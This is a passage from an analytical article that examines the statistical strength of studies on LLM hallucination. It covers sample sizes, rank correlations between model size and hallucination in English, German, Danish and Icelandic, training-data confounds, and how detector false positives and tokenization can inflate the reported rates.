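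Donaldson and colleagues put the limit on these four models' rate of invented citations at about 10%, rather than concluding that it was zero. They reasoned that detecting a rate of H takes at least about 1 ÷ H citations, which is ten for a rate of 10%. But a model that invents one citation in ten still has a 35% chance of producing ten real ones in a row. Ruling out a rate of 10% with 95% confidence takes about 30 citations, and ten would only rule out rates above about 26%. The 3 ÷ n rule, which is less exact for small samples, gives 30%. Most answers contained several citations, so even these limits are too low if invented citations tend to occur together.

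The study also reports that larger models generally invented fewer citations. However, the developers of three of the four models that invented none have not published parameter counts, so this finding depends partly on guesses.

### What five models can settle

To test whether size predicts hallucination, we can rank the five models by size and by hallucination rate and ask how often chance would produce an equally close match. Five models can appear in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. In only two of these does the hallucination rate always fall or always rise with size, so a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 2 ÷ 120, or 0.017. Swapping one pair of neighbours raises the p-value to 0.083, because ten of the 120 orders match at least that well. With five models, only a perfect match can give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

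The four languages give quite different results:

| Language | Rank correlation between size and hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Danish | −1.00 |
| Icelandic | −0.90 |
| English | −0.56 |
| German | −0.45 |

In Danish, the hallucination rate fell with each increase in model size. This is some evidence that size helps, but it is weaker than a p-value of 0.017 suggests. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-14B differed by only one percentage point, as did the two Cogito models, and both gaps are smaller than their standard errors. A different set of questions could easily have reversed the order within either pair. Danish also gave the strongest result of the four languages, and multiplying its p-value by four to correct for selecting it gives 0.067.

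The Danish and Icelandic correlations also depend partly on the smallest model. The other four can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect rank correlation among them would have a p-value of 0.083. The study therefore could not have found a significant rank correlation among models of 12 billion parameters or more.

How many models would be enough? If the true correlation between size and hallucination rate is r, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold is approximately

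n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ artanh r)²

where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, puts correlations on a scale where sampling error depends only on the number of models. For a correlation of 0.4, at which size would account for 16% of the variance, artanh r is 0.424 and a study needs about 47 models. Five models would give an 80% chance only if the correlation were about 0.96. The 17 models in the study of impossible programming requests could reliably detect one of about 0.63.

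These figures assume independent models, but models from one family share training data, design and often mistakes. Suppose a study takes four models from each family, and half of the variance in hallucination rates lies between families. For estimating an average rate, 47 such models give about as much information as 19 independent ones (47 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) ≈ 19). Researchers can lose less information when estimating the effect of size, because they can compare large and small models within each family. They would still need many families, since the trend can reverse within one, as it did in Qwen3 and Llama on PhantomBench.

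### Where the five models came from

Base model and further training may confound size comparisons involving the two largest models. According to Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), the company started with existing Llama and Qwen base models and trained them further using iterated distillation and amplification. In this method, a model uses extra computation to find a better answer and then learns to produce that answer more directly. LM Studio's download page, *cogito v1 preview qwen 32B by Deepcogito*, lists Qwen2.5-32B as the base of the 32-billion-parameter model. Deep Cogito's model card, *Cogito v1 preview*, lists Llama 3.1 70B as the base of the other.

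The base models were trained on different amounts of text in different numbers of languages. The table combines figures from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* and *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), which describes the other three families.

| Tested model | Base family | Pre-training tokens | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 | about 12 trillion | more than 140 |
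| Qwen3-0.6B and 14B | Qwen3 | about 36 trillion | 119 |
| Cogito Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5 | up to 18 trillion | 29 |
| Cogito Llama 70B | Llama 3.1 | about 15 trillion | 8 main languages |

In German, a 14-billion-parameter model beat one with 32 billion, but the smaller model came from a newer generation of Qwen trained on about twice as much text. The Qwen team reports that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model performs about as well on general benchmarks as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The German result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of changing only the number of parameters. It is also weak evidence that architecture matters, because the two generations have similar designs. Training data, language coverage and post-training are more likely explanations, if the gap is real at all.

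The effect of language coverage is just as hard to isolate. Among the four larger models, the two that officially cover more than 100 languages had Icelandic hallucination rates of 26% and 27%, while the two with narrower coverage had rates of 18% and 19%. This matches ul Islam and colleagues' claim that models with more declared languages hallucinate more. But the two models with broader coverage are also the smaller ones, so size could explain this pattern. Deep Cogito's post-training could also explain it, since both models above 14 billion parameters had it and no smaller model did. Still, the 70-billion-parameter model did relatively well even though Icelandic is not among Llama 3.1's eight main languages.

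The two Qwen3 models provide the best evidence on size. Qwen pre-trained both on the same text and distilled both from larger models. From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the hallucination rate fell from 17% to 4% in German and from 60% to 26% in Icelandic, far more than chance could explain. A single pair doesn't show where between the two sizes most of the improvement came. In Vectara's summarization test, Qwen2.5's rate fell steeply up to 7 billion parameters and then levelled off.

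### Classifier errors in different languages

All these rates depend on the classifiers' accuracy, which Thoresen and Smart report for only two languages, Danish and German. In both, the classifier labelled about 90% of test tokens correctly. Those tests used errors written by GPT-5-mini, and the models' own errors may be easier or harder to detect. There is no published accuracy figure for Icelandic, which has the highest hallucination rates. The researchers warn that false positives may raise the rates, especially in languages with less training text.

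A worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model really hallucinates in 5% of its answers in both English and Icelandic, and both classifiers catch 85% of those. If the English classifier also flags 1% of correct answers and the Icelandic one 12%, the reported rates are

English: 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 5%

Icelandic: 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.12 ≈ 16%

The published rates roughly limit how often the classifier could have wrongly flagged correct answers. If it treats all models alike, its false positive rate can't be much higher than the share of the best model's answers that it flags, which is about 1% in English and 18% in Icelandic. False positives could therefore account for a large part of the Icelandic rates. They could not by themselves explain why one model does much better than another in the same language, unless the models' answers differ in a way that affects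 the classifier.

Answer length is one such difference. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of tokens, independently of one another, it will flag at least one token in 5% of correct five-token answers but in 26% of correct 30-token answers. The smallest model's Danish results could reflect this. The classifier flagged at least one token in 52% of its answers but only 17% of its tokens overall, so many of the flagged answers probably contained a lot of supported text.

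Tokenization could make the problem worse. Most tokenizers are trained mainly on languages with a lot of text, so they split unfamiliar words from other languages into more pieces. Thoresen and Smart warn that this may raise token-level rates in those languages, but it does so only if the wrong parts of an answer, such as names, split more than the rest. If every word splits into twice as many pieces, a 20-token answer with four wrong tokens becomes a 40-token answer with eight, and the rate is still 20%. Extra tokens more easily inflate the share of answers with at least one flagged token. With a false-positive rate of 1% per token, 18% of correct 20-token answers would be flagged, compared with 33% of correct 40-token answers.

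### Why the two multilingual studies disagree

All five models hallucinated least in English, followed by German, Danish and Icelandic. That order matches the amount of text available in each language, but ul Islam and colleagues found no link between amount of text and hallucination rate. The studies may disagree partly because they covered different numbers of languages. There are only 24 ways to rank four languages, so even a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 0.083. The agreement between the five models adds little evidence, because they all answered the same questions and the same classifiers graded them.

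The 30-language study also corrected for detector errors, whereas Thoresen and Smart reported the flagged tokens and answers without correction. Uncorrected false positives could suggest a gap between languages where none exists.

A check that uses neither detector suggests that the Icelandic disadvantage is at least partly real. Smart tested other models on the same dataset and scored each answer by how closely its words matched the reference answer. The scores below are out of 100.

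| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71 | 70 | 74 | 64 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B Instruct | 79 | 77 | 77 | 69 |

Both models did worse in Icelandic than in the other three languages, but about as well in Danish as in English and German. This makes the high Danish hallucination rates more doubtful than the Icelandic ones. But a correct answer in different words also loses points, so a low score doesn't always mean the model hallucinated. Thoresen and Smart also tested different models.

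As in the 30-language study, the questions come from each language's own Wikipedia, so they may be easier in some languages than in others. The Mistral model scored 91 in Welsh and 79 in English, although it probably learned from far more English text. A likely reason is that many Welsh articles are short or follow a standard pattern, which makes their answers easier to find. ul Islam and colleagues used only articles of at least 2,000 characters, from Wikipedias with a minimum level of collaborative editing. This may have removed some of the easiest pages.

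The tasks also differ. Thoresen and Smart asked for one particular fact in each question, whereas models in the 30-language study wrote long answers and could leave out facts they had not learned.

That can't be the whole explanation, because another study of long answers did find differences. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, asked Llama, Qwen and Aya models to write biographies in 19 languages and checked the biographies against Wikipedia. Hallucination rates varied, particularly between languages with a lot of text and those with little.

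Models probably hallucinate more in Icelandic than in English when they answer from a document, but by less than the published rates suggest. A better test would use the same passages and questions in every language and have people check a sample of the answers. If the Icelandic classifier wrongly flagged 10% of correct answers, 200 hand-checked correct answers would be enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of about two percentage points.
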